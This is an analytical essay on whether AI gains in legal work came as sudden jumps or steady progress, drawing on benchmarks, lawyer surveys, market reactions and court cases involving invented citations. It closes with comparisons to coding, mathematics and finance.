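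This looks more like waves than the MIT ratings do, but part of the pattern comes from how the study measures progress. When the oldest model already solves nearly all the easy tasks, newer models have little room to improve except on the hard ones. The study also defines difficulty by how often these same models succeed, so a task that only the newest ones can do automatically counts as hard. The difference between benchmarks is more informative. On the medical benchmark, which grades advice with a rubric written by physicians, newer models didn't gain more on harder tasks and weren't clearly more consistent. That benchmark is the most similar to the written answers that MIT's raters judged, and it produced similar results.

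A tight limit on computing can also hide a jump. When McFadyen and colleagues raised the limit on each mathematics problem from the usual 1 million tokens to 10 million, models' success rose by about 12 points on average. The two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving at smaller budgets than their successors did, so a test with a tight budget underrates the newest models most. MIT's format, with one short answer per prompt, gave newer models very little room to benefit from more computing.

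### GDPval

Mertens and colleagues name OpenAI's GDPval as the closest comparison to their own study. GDPval compares AI output with human work in 44 American occupations, including law. Experienced professionals from each occupation wrote the tasks, which often include reference files and require a finished document, spreadsheet or presentation. Other professionals compare the AI's version with the human expert's without knowing which is which, and either pick the better one or call a tie.

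OpenAI reports that professionals rated the model's work at least as good as the human's in 38.8% of comparisons for GPT-5 (August 2025), 70.9% for GPT-5.2 (December 2025) and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 (March 2026). The four-month rise from 38.8% to 70.9% is about 1.35 in log-odds, more than the MIT trend would produce in three years.

| Model | Business cases, partial credit | Business cases, complete answers | GDPval, as good as the human's or better |
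| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 63.9% | 13.2% | |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.7% | | |
| GPT-5 | 84.9% | 46.5% | 38.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | | | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.2% | 47.6% | 83.0% |

From GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, the last two rows, complete answers to the business cases rose by about one point, while the GDPval score more than doubled. Models answer a business case in a single text response, but many GDPval tasks require a well-made file. The simplest explanation is that the models' analysis improved slowly while their ability to turn it into a professional-looking product improved quickly. That would make file-making what Mollick calls a reverse salient.

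Scoring a model by how often it beats a human expert also builds in a threshold. If most pairs are close, a model that goes from slightly worse than the expert to slightly better wins many more comparisons without having improved much. Some of the gain may also come from training aimed at the test, because OpenAI designed the test, published part of it and trains the models that take it. The gain is still the best evidence from outside law of a sudden rise in work that professionals consider good enough, and it came in the months after the release of the newest models in the MIT study.

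GDPval can't show whether performance on legal work rose as suddenly. Its public part has only five tasks for each occupation, 220 in total, so a better result on one task can move the score for lawyers by up to 20 points. That makes the score too coarse to distinguish a step from ordinary progress between two releases.

### Which kind of task tells more

Mertens and colleagues think METR's slope is steeper than MIT's because METR's tasks, such as finding a subtle bug, have definite right answers, while most office work is open-ended. The other explanations they tested did not account for the gap. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks only changed its slope from −1.08 to −0.99. Raters' mistakes about how long a task takes would flatten a curve, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to turn METR's slope into MIT's.

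METR's published work is consistent with both results. METR had already found that length predicts difficulty on some sets of tasks and not on others. It excludes a benchmark from its main analysis if the slope is below 0.25 per doubling of length for most models. MIT's slope of −0.27 per tenfold increase is about 0.08 per doubling, well under that cutoff. For tasks like these, METR recommends reporting the plain success rate, as Mertens and colleagues also prefer.

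METR's explanation of why some curves are flat helps in judging legal work. Models answer questions about hour-long videos almost as well as questions about short ones, probably because each question depends on only a few moments. Length makes a task harder when it adds steps that all have to go right. On this view, a legal question with a one-page answer should behave like MIT's tasks, since it has few points to get right. A data room review should behave more like METR's tasks, since every extra contract is another chance to miss a clause.

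AI can also reach the same level in different fields at different times without any jump. METR found that models' time horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning tasks but growing at a similar rate, which put them about two years behind. Self-driving improved much more slowly, by about 0.6 doublings a year. METR did not examine law, and it notes that its benchmarks barely test the main skills of managers or nurses.

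METR's critics think its tasks are too artificial to show much about ordinary jobs. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* calls them contrived and objects that the people who set the human times were a small and biased sample of METR's peers. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* asked in May 2025 why people still wrote their own emails if AI could do hour-long tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google to argue that real work is messier. He writes that the length of task AI could handle inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied.

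METR concedes much of this. It describes its tasks as "cleaner" than real work and reports that agents score substantially lower when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. One of the main researchers behind the measure wrote in a note for METR that a time horizon of a given number of hours doesn't mean anyone can delegate tasks of that length, because some work needs a success rate of 98% or more before it is worth automating. The same note gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a margin of error from under 2 hours to over 20. A measure that imprecise can establish a trend over years, but it can't show whether one release was a step.

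In November 2026 METR updated its measure in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new tasks include longer ones and some that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, says that some abilities are still improving exponentially but that models do worse on judgment than on coding. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on coding and mathematics by checking its answers automatically, but they have no such check for deciding which research direction to pursue.

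Legal assignments contain both kinds of work. Finding every change-of-control clause in a data room has a right answer that a developer can check and train against, so progress on it could follow METR's steeper curve. Deciding how seriously a buyer should take each clause and what to tell the board has no such answer, and experienced partners may disagree. A model could get much better at finding the clauses within a few releases while its advice improved only at the slower pace of the MIT ratings.

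## Adoption and errors in legal practice

If a new model opened law in the sense that adoption jumped, lawyers' use of AI or spending on it should have risen sharply soon after its release. Company deals, share prices, surveys and court decisions can be compared with the release dates to check this.

### Deals and share prices

The first large acquisition in legal AI followed the release of a new model. In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, the legal research company Casetext introduced CoCounsel, an assistant built on the model. That June, Thomson Reuters agreed to buy Casetext for $650 million. The sale fits Bustamante's view that GPT-4 opened law to AI, although a purchase price reflects the buyer's expectations, not how many lawyers already use the product.

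Harvey's growth is harder to tie to a model release. Its chief executive, Winston Weinberg, started the company in July 2022, before ChatGPT existed, according to Sequoia Capital's *How AI Breakout Harvey is Transforming Legal Services, with CEO Winston Weinberg*. Investors valued Harvey at $3 billion in February 2025 and $8 billion that December. Its valuation has since reached $11 billion, according to Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession's *AI & the Legal Profession*. Legora's valuation rose from $675 million to $1.8 billion between May and October 2025. Scores on short legal tests rose only a little in those months, so investors were probably betting on sales growth and later models.

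Harvey is worth about ten times as much as the largest company selling AI for accounting. Accountants can use the same models, so Roberts and Wilkins, who lead the Harvard project, argue that something else explains the gap. They say lawyers have spent a century making themselves necessary to business, so that no deal closes without one. They may be right, but the models' weakness at accounting may also have contributed to the gap. In the business school cases that Patel and colleagues used, accounting was one of the subjects in which GPT-4 Turbo started low.

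The sharpest market reaction came on February 3, 2026, when Anthropic's legal plug-ins, which let Claude review documents and sort confidentiality agreements, set off a one-day fall of $285 billion in software shares, according to 3 Geeks and a Law Blog (2026). Thomson Reuters' shares fell by more than 30% in the initial selloff, according to *Legal AI is splitting in two* by Wong (2026), the company's chief product officer. Anthropic didn't release its stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, until February 5, so investors were reacting to a new way of packaging models that were already on sale.

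Later that month, Thomson Reuters announced that CoCounsel had a million users, and its shares rose 11%, their biggest one-day gain since 2009. Wong concludes that the plug-ins threaten startups like Harvey more than companies that own legal content, but Wong is a Thomson Reuters executive and has an interest in that conclusion. Neither announcement was about a new model, so these price swings are poor evidence of when AI got better at law.

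OpenAI's Astra for Law, released on September 17, went to only a handful of law firms at first, The Indian Express reported. By then Anthropic offered 12 legal plug-ins. The surveys below are too early to show whether the September release changed how most lawyers work.

### What surveys of lawyers show

LexisNexis has surveyed British lawyers about generative AI since July 2023. The early figures in the table come from its reports *Lawyers cross into the new era of generative AI* and *Fast law*, and the later ones from *The AI culture clash*, *Integrating AI into legal workflows* and *Scaling up*. The last column gives the share who said AI was embedded in their organization's strategy and operations. Blank cells mean none of these reports gives a figure.

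| Survey | Respondents | Use AI | Plan to use it | AI embedded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2023 | | 11% | | |
| January 2024 | over 1,200 | 26% | about a third | |
| September 2024 | over 800 | 41% | 41% | |
| January 2025 | | 46% | 38% | |
| August 2025 | over 700 | 61% | 32% | 17% |
| January 2026 | 848 | | | 17% |
| Mid-2026 | 543 | 94% | | 29% |

Use grew by one to three percentage points a month, fastest after August 2025. Some of that last rise may come from changes in the survey wording. The January 2024 figure counts people who used generative AI at least once a month, and the next few count people who used it "for work purposes". The 2026 figure leaves out only the 6% who said they didn't use AI tools, so it could include a lawyer who once tried a summary button in her search software.

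Many of the new users also seem to have decided to adopt AI before any of the 2026 models existed. In August 2025, 61% of respondents used AI and another 32% planned to, for a total of 93%. Almost exactly that share used it a year later, although the two surveys had different respondents.

The surveys are too far apart to show when a step in adoption happened, because several models were released between each survey and the next. The first survey came four months after GPT-4's release, so there is no earlier figure to compare it with.

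The share of organizations with AI embedded in their operations was flat from August 2025 to January 2026, then rose by 12 points in about half a year. LexisNexis calls this rise sharp in *Lawyer preference for AI grounded in legal sources rises to 81%* (2026). In January, fewer than a third of respondents at large firms and in companies' in-house legal teams reported that AI was embedded in their operations. By mid-2026, 57% of those at large firms and 43% of those in in-house teams did. Since both groups rose, a different mix of respondents can't easily explain the change. But the rise has several other possible explanations. Opus 4.6, the legal plug-ins, Claude in Microsoft Word and Claude Fable 5 all came out in those months, and some firms were presumably spending budgets they had set the year before.

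LexisNexis also asked in mid-2026 whether lawyers now depend on AI to do their jobs. Ten percent said yes, and the share was 15% at large firms, 13% in-house and 6% at the Bar (the UK's specialist courtroom advocates). In August 2025 it had asked a different question, and 11% of the lawyers who used AI said they relied on it heavily for day-to-day work. That share was 7% at large and medium firms and 18% in-house. Reliance at large firms may have doubled in a year, but the in-house figure fell, and the 2025 question left out non-users. With 543 respondents spread over seven kinds of employer, the 15% probably represents a couple of dozen people.

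A survey by Legora found far more reliance. Its headline figure was 87% (Robbie, 2026, *87% of in-house teams couldn't work without AI*), compared with LexisNexis's 13%. Legora asked about teams, while LexisNexis asked about individuals. A department might find it painful to give up a contract tool even if few of its lawyers feel they personally depend on it.

American surveys show that lawyers' use of AI has grown a great deal. The State Bar of Texas surveyed a random sample of 30,000 lawyers, and 1,553 (about 5%) replied. Legal Newsline's *Survey* reports that the share using AI rose from 30% in 2024 to 62% in 2026, and from 51% to 87% among in-house lawyers. The stated margin of error is 2 points, but lawyers interested in AI were probably more willing to reply. Law360 Pulse's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* reports that 70% of attorneys at law firms use AI at least weekly, up sharply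 from 2025. Both surveys compare only two points in time.

Surveys also differ on when people started using AI. In a 2026 survey of the UK and Ireland by Clio, a legal software company, 89% of legal professionals used AI and 70% had adopted it in the past year, according to the Law Gazette. That implies between 19% and 27% were using it a year earlier, depending on whether the 70% refers to all respondents or only to users. LexisNexis had already found 46% using it in January 2025, so Clio's survey alone makes adoption look much more sudden.

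### A sidebar in Word

Lawyers may have changed how they work because AI became easier to use, not because it became more capable. 3 Geeks and a Law Blog argues that the February 5 releases of Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex changed little about how lawyers worked the next morning. It attributes the change to Anthropic's April 10 release of a test version of Claude for Word.

Before Claude for Word, lawyers without a specialist tool copied text from Word into a browser, asked a question, pasted the answer back and fixed the formatting. Claude for Word works in a sidebar and returns its edits as tracked changes, which a lawyer can accept or reject one by one, like a colleague's. It keeps numbering, defined terms and cross-references intact. One conversation can also cover a purchase agreement in Word, the valuation in Excel and the slides summarizing the deal.

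This is a plausible account of a jump in adoption without a jump in ability, much like Mollick's example of Claude's artifacts. But the post appeared within days of the release, too early to know whether lawyers had changed their habits, and it gives no usage figures. It also excludes lawyers who already had a Harvey or Legora add-in. Many of those lawyers work at large firms, where 57% of respondents say AI is now embedded, so Claude for Word is unlikely to be the main reason for that figure.

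Weinberg gives models more of the credit. He told Sequoia, which has invested in Harvey, that part of Harvey's market opens up whenever models improve or gain a new feature. His example was OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web extensively and writes a report. He immediately saw that capital markets lawyers could use it to study a market, one step in a process of perhaps a hundred. On this account, each release opens steps within legal jobs, and a company like Harvey still has to connect them. He doubts that a lawyer will soon be able to type "Merge, please" and get a completed merger, partly because the lawyer needs to exercise judgment along the way.

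### Confidentiality, consent and billing

Some limits on adoption have little to do with a model's quality, because lawyers must protect clients' secrets. Attorney-client privilege keeps confidential communications between lawyer and client out of evidence, but it can be lost if outsiders see them. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that privilege didn't cover documents a defendant had prepared with Claude on his own initiative. A firm using a secure tool is in a different position, but the ruling gave firms a reason to read a supplier's terms before putting client papers into its software. OpenAI stressed its data terms when it launched Astra for Law. It keeps no data from law firms that connect through its programming interface, and by default its staff don't read what firms enter in ChatGPT Enterprise.

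In the mid-2026 LexisNexis survey, 59% of lawyers named strong data privacy and security as a leading consideration in choosing a technology provider, ahead of cost. In Texas, the most common reason lawyers gave for choosing not to use AI was ethical concerns, cited by 59% of them. Those concerns could include a fear of filing something false, which a better model would ease. The most common worry in the LexisNexis survey is inaccurate or invented information, so a model's ability still matters to these lawyers.

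The need for client consent has probably slowed adoption less than the rules suggest. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) says lawyers need a client's informed consent before they put confidential information into a tool that learns from what users enter. Yet in Clio's survey, only 7% of clients remembered their lawyer telling them that AI was involved. Some had surely forgotten a line in an engagement letter, and many uses don't require consent. Still, if the rule had been holding firms back, more clients would have been aware of it.

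The pace of adoption depends partly on clients. Weinberg says companies commission some legal work as a compliance check or for insurance, so even when the technology works, their own lawyers must be comfortable with AI doing it.

Hourly billing gives firms mixed incentives to use AI. Under Opinion 512, a lawyer who charges by the hour can bill only the time she spent, so a faster draft earns less unless she fills the hours with other work. In the August 2025 survey, 56% of AI users in private practice intended to fill them that way. The share of lawyers who expect AI to change how firms bill rose gradually, from 40% in January 2025 to 55% in mid-2026. Firms can wait, since profits at the hundred highest-earning American firms have grown by about 54% since 2019. Clients are moving faster. According to the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, 65% of corporate legal departments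 are taking work in-house, and the share expecting to spend more on outside firms has fallen from 58% to 37%.

### What use can reveal about ability

Lawyers use AI most for legal research, which 69% of respondents named in the mid-2026 survey. On Legal Research Bench, the best agents answer just over half the questions fully correctly. Many lawyers evidently find partly correct answers useful, because they check them and build on them. Wide use therefore shows that AI is good enough to help someone who reviews its work, a much lower standard than the fully correct answers the all-pass rate requires.

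Lawyers' confidence has not grown with use. The share who worry about inaccurate output rose from 57% at the beginning of 2024 to 77% in August 2025 and 83% in mid-2026, while models were making fewer errors. Experience may have taught lawyers to be careful, or press coverage of invented cases may have alarmed them. One in-house legal leader told LexisNexis that "sometimes reviewing AI outputs can take as long as if you drafted it yourself." For that team, even a much better model might save little time until the lawyers trust it enough to review less.

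Lawyers can also adopt AI before it is good at legal work. LexisNexis found that use more than doubled between July 2023 and January 2024, when the leading models were still doing badly in Linklaters' test of English law. So a rise in use doesn't show when the models' legal skill improved, and slow uptake doesn't prove that they lack it. A better measure would be the share of each model's drafts that lawyers send out after only a light check, but none of these surveys asked about that.

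### Invented citations in court

Court decisions offer evidence about mistakes in real legal work. In June 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who teaches at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a worldwide database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of decisions in which a party relied on AI-generated falsehoods, usually invented citations. It isn't meant to track every false citation or every use of AI in court.

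The table gives American cases by year. The first column comes from Langham (2026), writing for the Maryland State Bar Association. The second comes from Vaquill (2026), a legal data company that downloaded the database and counted the entries involving lawyers.

| Year | All US cases | US cases involving lawyers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 11 | 4 |
| 2024 | 37 | 14 |
| 2025 | 524 | 207 |
| 2026 | 668 (to late July) | 361 (to October) |

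Most of the remaining American cases come from people representing themselves. They account for 885 of the 1,492 American entries in Vaquill's count, and surveys of lawyers don't include them.

The number of hallucination cases found in legal filings has started to fall worldwide. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and by November 23 he had found 117 for the fourth (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). He attributes the decline mainly to better models and tools.

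The fall may be smaller than it looks, because Charlotin finds many cases late. His database held 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By November 2026 it held 2,334, of which 944 dated from before 2026, so he must have added more than 200 older cases in the meantime, an increase of about a third. A similar increase would raise the third-quarter count from 376 to about 500, above the current figure for the first quarter. Late additions will probably be fewer now that many people send him cases, but confirming the decline will take another year of data.

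Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, says he knew of two or three British cases in February 2025 and expected better technology to have largely solved the problem by now. Instead, his collection reached 100 entries in October 2026, including suspected and disputed ones. About 64% involve people representing themselves and 18% involve lawyers.

### Why cases can rise while models improve

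A case enters such a database only if somebody drafts a filing with AI, the model makes an error, the drafter misses it, a judge or opponent notices it, and the court mentions it in a decision that outsiders can find. A better model makes the error less likely but does not reduce the number of filings drafted with AI. If three times as many filings involve AI and the model makes errors half as often, the number of filings with errors still rises by 50%.

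The same thing has happened in science. Researchers gave 20 language models prompts that had exposed older models' flaws and found that new models almost never invent academic references, according to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*. Yet invented references in published work have become more common since 2023, probably because more people use language models, including old ones. Yin (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers for *LLM hallucinations in the wild* and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 alone cite 146,932 references that don't exist. These were especially common in fields that adopted AI quickly.

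The rise in court cases is too large to come only from more lawyers using AI. American cases involving lawyers rose about fifteenfold, from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, while the share of Texas lawyers using AI only doubled between 2024 and 2026. Lawyers who already used AI were probably using it in more of their filings, and courts and opponents had learned to look for invented cases. Charlotin started the database in April 2025, which also made older cases easier to find.

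Many errors go uncounted. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) points out that judges miss many errors, don't always mention the ones they spot, and mostly sit in state trial courts whose decisions never reach the usual legal databases. The share of errors detected may also change as models improve. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports that of 3,609 errors reviewed by the company LawDistrict, 53% were invented cases, 26% were misdescriptions of real cases and 20% were false quotations. If newer models stop inventing cases but still misdescribe real ones, which is harder to catch, the official count will fall faster than the number of errors.

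The database also can't link errors to model generations. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, 466 list the tool as implied or unidentified. Between 30 and 40 name a product sold to lawyers, and about 57 name ChatGPT or a GPT model, but "ChatGPT" could mean anything from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.

Some errors have more to do with the lawyer than with the model. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes a Louisiana case in which a law clerk found invented quotations in a draft that Claude had written. The lawyer asked Claude to fix them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven false or misrepresented quotations, fined the lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course.

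### What courts and bar associations require

Most of the rules predate AI. Lawyers are responsible for the accuracy of what they file, however they produced it, and must read the cases they cite. Carla Wale, who directs the law library at the University of Washington School of Law, describes this as the baseline in KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). Opinion 512 adds that managing lawyers must set clear policies on AI, and that how much checking is needed depends on the tool and the task.

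Courts disagree about whether to add their own rules on AI. Some require lawyers to label work they produced with AI. Joe Patrice, an editor at the website Above the Law, expects such labels to become useless because AI will soon be part of nearly all the software lawyers use. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit considered requiring lawyers to certify their use of AI but decided against it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that one state changed its court rules to require verification that the authorities in a filing "exist and are accurately cited". Lee's *AI Hallucinations and the Discipline of Legal Authority* explains that the English High Court, in its 2025 *Ayinde* ruling, called for leadership, training and regulation across the profession as well as care by individual lawyers.

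Penalties vary widely. The median payment in American cases involving lawyers is $3,000, but one Oregon case cost a lawyer about $110,000. Judges often punish lawyers more for hiding an error than for making it. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practicing before it for six months. The court wrote that lighter sanctions might have been enough if they had disclosed their use of AI and apologized.

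Lawyers who use specialist products have the same duties. In April 2026 the Sixth Circuit, in a case involving a lawyer who had used CoCounsel, warned that the risk of errors remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers." A better model makes fewer mistakes, but the lawyer still has to read every case it cites. Until the courts relax that duty, a brief will take at least as long as reading its authorities, however good the model is.

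## Software, mathematics, finance and drug discovery compared with law

Programmers report a more sudden change than lawyers do, and no court makes them read every line of code they use. Andrej Karpathy wrote that coding agents "basically work since" December 2025, in a post that Willison (2026) quoted in February. Harvey cited the remark when it released its benchmark. Karpathy thought the newer models were better at staying coherent and persisting through long tasks. He had been skeptical of agents as recently as October, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English*.

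Bustamante counted coding as open since 2024, but his January 2026 essay listed mathematics, finance and drug discovery among the fields that models had not yet opened. Nearly a year of new model releases has since tested that list.

### The coding shift of December 2025

SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, shows no jump around that December. Each task is a real problem reported in an open-source project, and the model succeeds if its fix passes the project's automated tests. In *From BERT to Frontier Agents*, Kaliaperumal (2026) collected scores on the benchmark and fitted a trend in which the odds of success (the chance of solving a task divided by the chance of failing) grew about 5.8-fold a year. The table compares the growth between some of those scores with the growth the trend predicts.

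| Model | Date | Score | Growth in odds since the row above | Growth the trend predicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Oct 2024 | 49.0% | | |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 72.5% | 2.7× | 2.8× |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 74.9% | 1.1× | 1.6× |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 76.8% | 1.1× | 1.6× |
| GPT-5.5 | Apr 2026 | 85.1% | 1.7× | 2.1× |
| Claude Opus 5 | Jul 2026 | 97.0% | 5.7× | 1.6× |

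Claude Opus 4.5, the model that programmers most often credit with the change, would have needed to score about 82% to keep up with the trend. The series mixes developers' own scores with independent ones, so differences of a few points mean little. The big gain in July is also partly due to the switch from a score that OpenAI reported to an independent one.

This benchmark could have missed a jump in usable work. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that project maintainers would reject about half of the fixes that passed the tests. The agents weren't allowed to revise their work after feedback, as a human programmer would, so METR doesn't consider this a basic limit on what they can do. If maintainers accepted Opus 4.5's fixes much more often, programmers would have noticed a big improvement even though the benchmark score hardly changed. METR tested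 agents only up to mid or late 2025, so its results can't show whether that happened.

Programmers' accounts differ on when the improvement came. Willison (2025) wrote in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* that a preview of the model did most of the work on a large revision of his software over a weekend. When the preview expired, he went back to the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 and kept working at the same pace. Six weeks later he called the Opus 4.5 release an inflection point. A programmer writing in *An AI Odyssey, Part 4*, on John D. Cook's blog, noticed two large improvements, one in the summer of 2025 and one that winter. He estimated that AI's contribution to his coding effort had risen from 20% in August to about 60%.

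The delay has several possible explanations. *Claude Code Hits Different*, a piece in the newsletter Interconnects, reports that the jump seemed to come weeks after Opus 4.5 went into Claude Code, and tentatively attributes it to a small change in the product. Fowler adds that the Christmas break gave busy programmers time to try the new models. Willison's weekend suggests that ordinary work may also be too easy to show the difference between two good models.

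The best evidence on timing comes from Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared the number of commits, or recorded bundles of changes, made by people who started using AI tools with the number made by similar developers in the same week a year earlier. Among people who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks, the gain in commits shrank and then leveled off while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were Anthropic's best models. It rose sharply once Opus 4.5 came out.

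These users had been practicing for months, so they might have become better at using the tool. But early users of GitHub Copilot, whose underlying model stayed the same through the second half of 2022, showed no such late rise. The Christmas break can't explain the rise, because the data on Claude Code end on December 22. A product update in the same weeks could have caused it, and about four weeks of data can't show whether the gain lasted.

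In software, AI use began rising sharply within weeks of one release, and the amount of usable work probably did too. The benchmark shows no matching jump in ability. Willison described this pattern in January.

### How much more software came out

AI tools have increased the amount of code developers write much more than the amount of software they finish. Demirer and colleagues estimate that developers who used all three kinds of AI tool (autocomplete, agents that work alongside them, and agents that work alone) made 180% more commits, worked on 50% more projects, and published 30% more releases, the numbered versions that users install. In four app marketplaces, more new apps appeared after mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise.

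Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a production model in which each stage combines human effort with the output of the previous stage. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between the two at 0.25, which means the two inputs have to be combined in nearly fixed proportions. Extra code therefore has to wait for human review and does little to make up for scarce human attention, as it could if the elasticity were well above 1. Most of these estimates cover work done before Opus 4.5, so the numbers for 2026 could be higher.

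*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows a company that ordered its developers to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests, which are proposed changes awaiting approval, grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, and AI wrote about 90% of them. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The company kept up because people reviewed a smaller share of pull requests, down from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to about 84%. Reviewers also approved about twice as many changes without comment.

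Reversals of earlier changes rose 1.4 times per developer while pull requests rose 1.8 times, so the company's lighter checks apparently did not cause a large increase in visible faults. That count would not include faults that nobody had noticed yet. Law firms cannot use lighter checks for the cases they cite in court filings.

### Mathematics

OpenAI (October 2026), in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's models found the proof on October 18, and a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, was ready the next day. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room one needs to turn a needle, in every dimension. Human mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only in 2025. Bustamante's January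 2026 statement that models could not prove new theorems on open problems was therefore out of date by the autumn.

On December 2, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. The question concerns operators, which are rules for transforming the points of a space. It asks whether every well-behaved operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller space inside it into itself. Claude's paper gives an operator that doesn't. Computer proof checkers accepted a formal version, according to the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras (December 2026), in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*

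These results followed a series of smaller ones. In May 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an agent that improves programs by trial and error, arranged 593 equal spheres to touch a central one in eleven dimensions, one more than the previous record. In July 2026 Anthropic reported a perfect score for Claude Opus 5 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, based on its own grading. Benjamin Todd reports in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) that by September models had reached 94% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems.

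One result arrived in two stages. *The Mathocalypse* (Scott Aaronson, October 2026) describes algorithms that OpenAI published on October 6 for the Fourier transform, a calculation used throughout signal processing. For n data points, they need very slightly fewer than the n log n steps of the standard method. Seven weeks later OpenAI proved that the minimum, in the standard model of such calculations, is about n times the square root of log n. If OpenAI had published only the second result, the gap between the first improvement and the best possible one would have been easy to miss.

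The famous results are still bunched into about two months, which looks more like a threshold than a steady climb. All-or-nothing grading would produce this pattern, because a proof with one wrong step fails. The labs also partly chose the dates, since OpenAI released hundreds of results on October 6 alone. No single model release explains the results. An internal Anthropic model found the invariant subspace argument, so customers couldn't have bought that ability at the time. Mathematics opened, in Bustamante's sense, without a product launch.

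### Finance

Bustamante's evidence on finance was Finance Agent, a Vals AI benchmark that tests the work of an entry-level analyst. For one question, the agent has to work out how much Netflix's share repurchases changed between the last quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2024. It has to find two annual reports and add up the monthly figures in each to get the answer, a fall of 79%. In the first results, in 2025, OpenAI's o3 led with 48.3% at an average cost of $3.69 per answer, according to The Decoder. Bustamante gave the best score as 56.6%.

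Vals AI changed the test along the way, so the later scores, which appear to climb steadily, are not all directly comparable. The table comes from Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1*, *Finance Agent v2* and *Vals Index*. The last column shows the same model's score on the next version.

| Version | Date of result | Leading model | Score | Same model, next version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1 | May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 64.4% | 51.5% |
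| 2 | October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 65.4% | 67.7% |
| 2.1 | November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 69.5% | |

Part of the rise from 56.6% to 64.4% could come from the revision in early 2026, when Vals AI had finance experts recheck the questions, replaced the search tool, gave the agents clearer instructions and switched to a newer AI judge. Version 2 was much harder, with stricter limits on rounding and "dealbreaker" requirements that an answer must meet to get any credit. On the same version of the test, the October leader is 14 points better than the May leader, but the change to version 2 makes the gap look like one point. The rise to 69.5% overstates the improvement, because Claude Opus 5.5 gained 9 points just from the move from version 2 to version 2.1.

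Within version 2, no release from Anthropic or OpenAI stands out. Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 scored 51.5%, 53.9% and 58.6%, and Opus 5.5 scored the same as Opus 5. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra all scored between 51% and 54%. Google's scores jumped more, from 43.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 57.9% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, but much of that gain was catching up with the other two companies.

Targeted training could matter more than a new generation in finance too. Ling 3.0 Flash, a cheap model, scored 30.3%, while Ling 3.0 Flash Fin, a version apparently trained for finance, scored 54.9% at 4 cents per question. That gain of nearly 25 points is larger than the gap between Opus 4.7 and Gemini 4 Argon.

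The best models do some parts of the job much better than others. They get over 80% of the credit for summarizing filings, extracting figures and analyzing earnings, but at most 52.0% for comparing the valuations of similar companies and 34.5% for financial modeling, such as estimating what a company is worth from its future cash flows. The top score on Vals AI's separate test of building financial models in Excel is 77.4%, so the result for modeling depends on the test.

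AI agents still trail professionals on full financial research reports. *AI Financial Research Benchmarks*, by AllMind, a company that sells AI for this work, reports that professionals' forecasts missed the actual figures by 17.1% on a standard error measure. The agents' errors ranged from 17.5%, nearly matching the professionals, to 27.6%. The agents' reports were also less coherent and less thorough.

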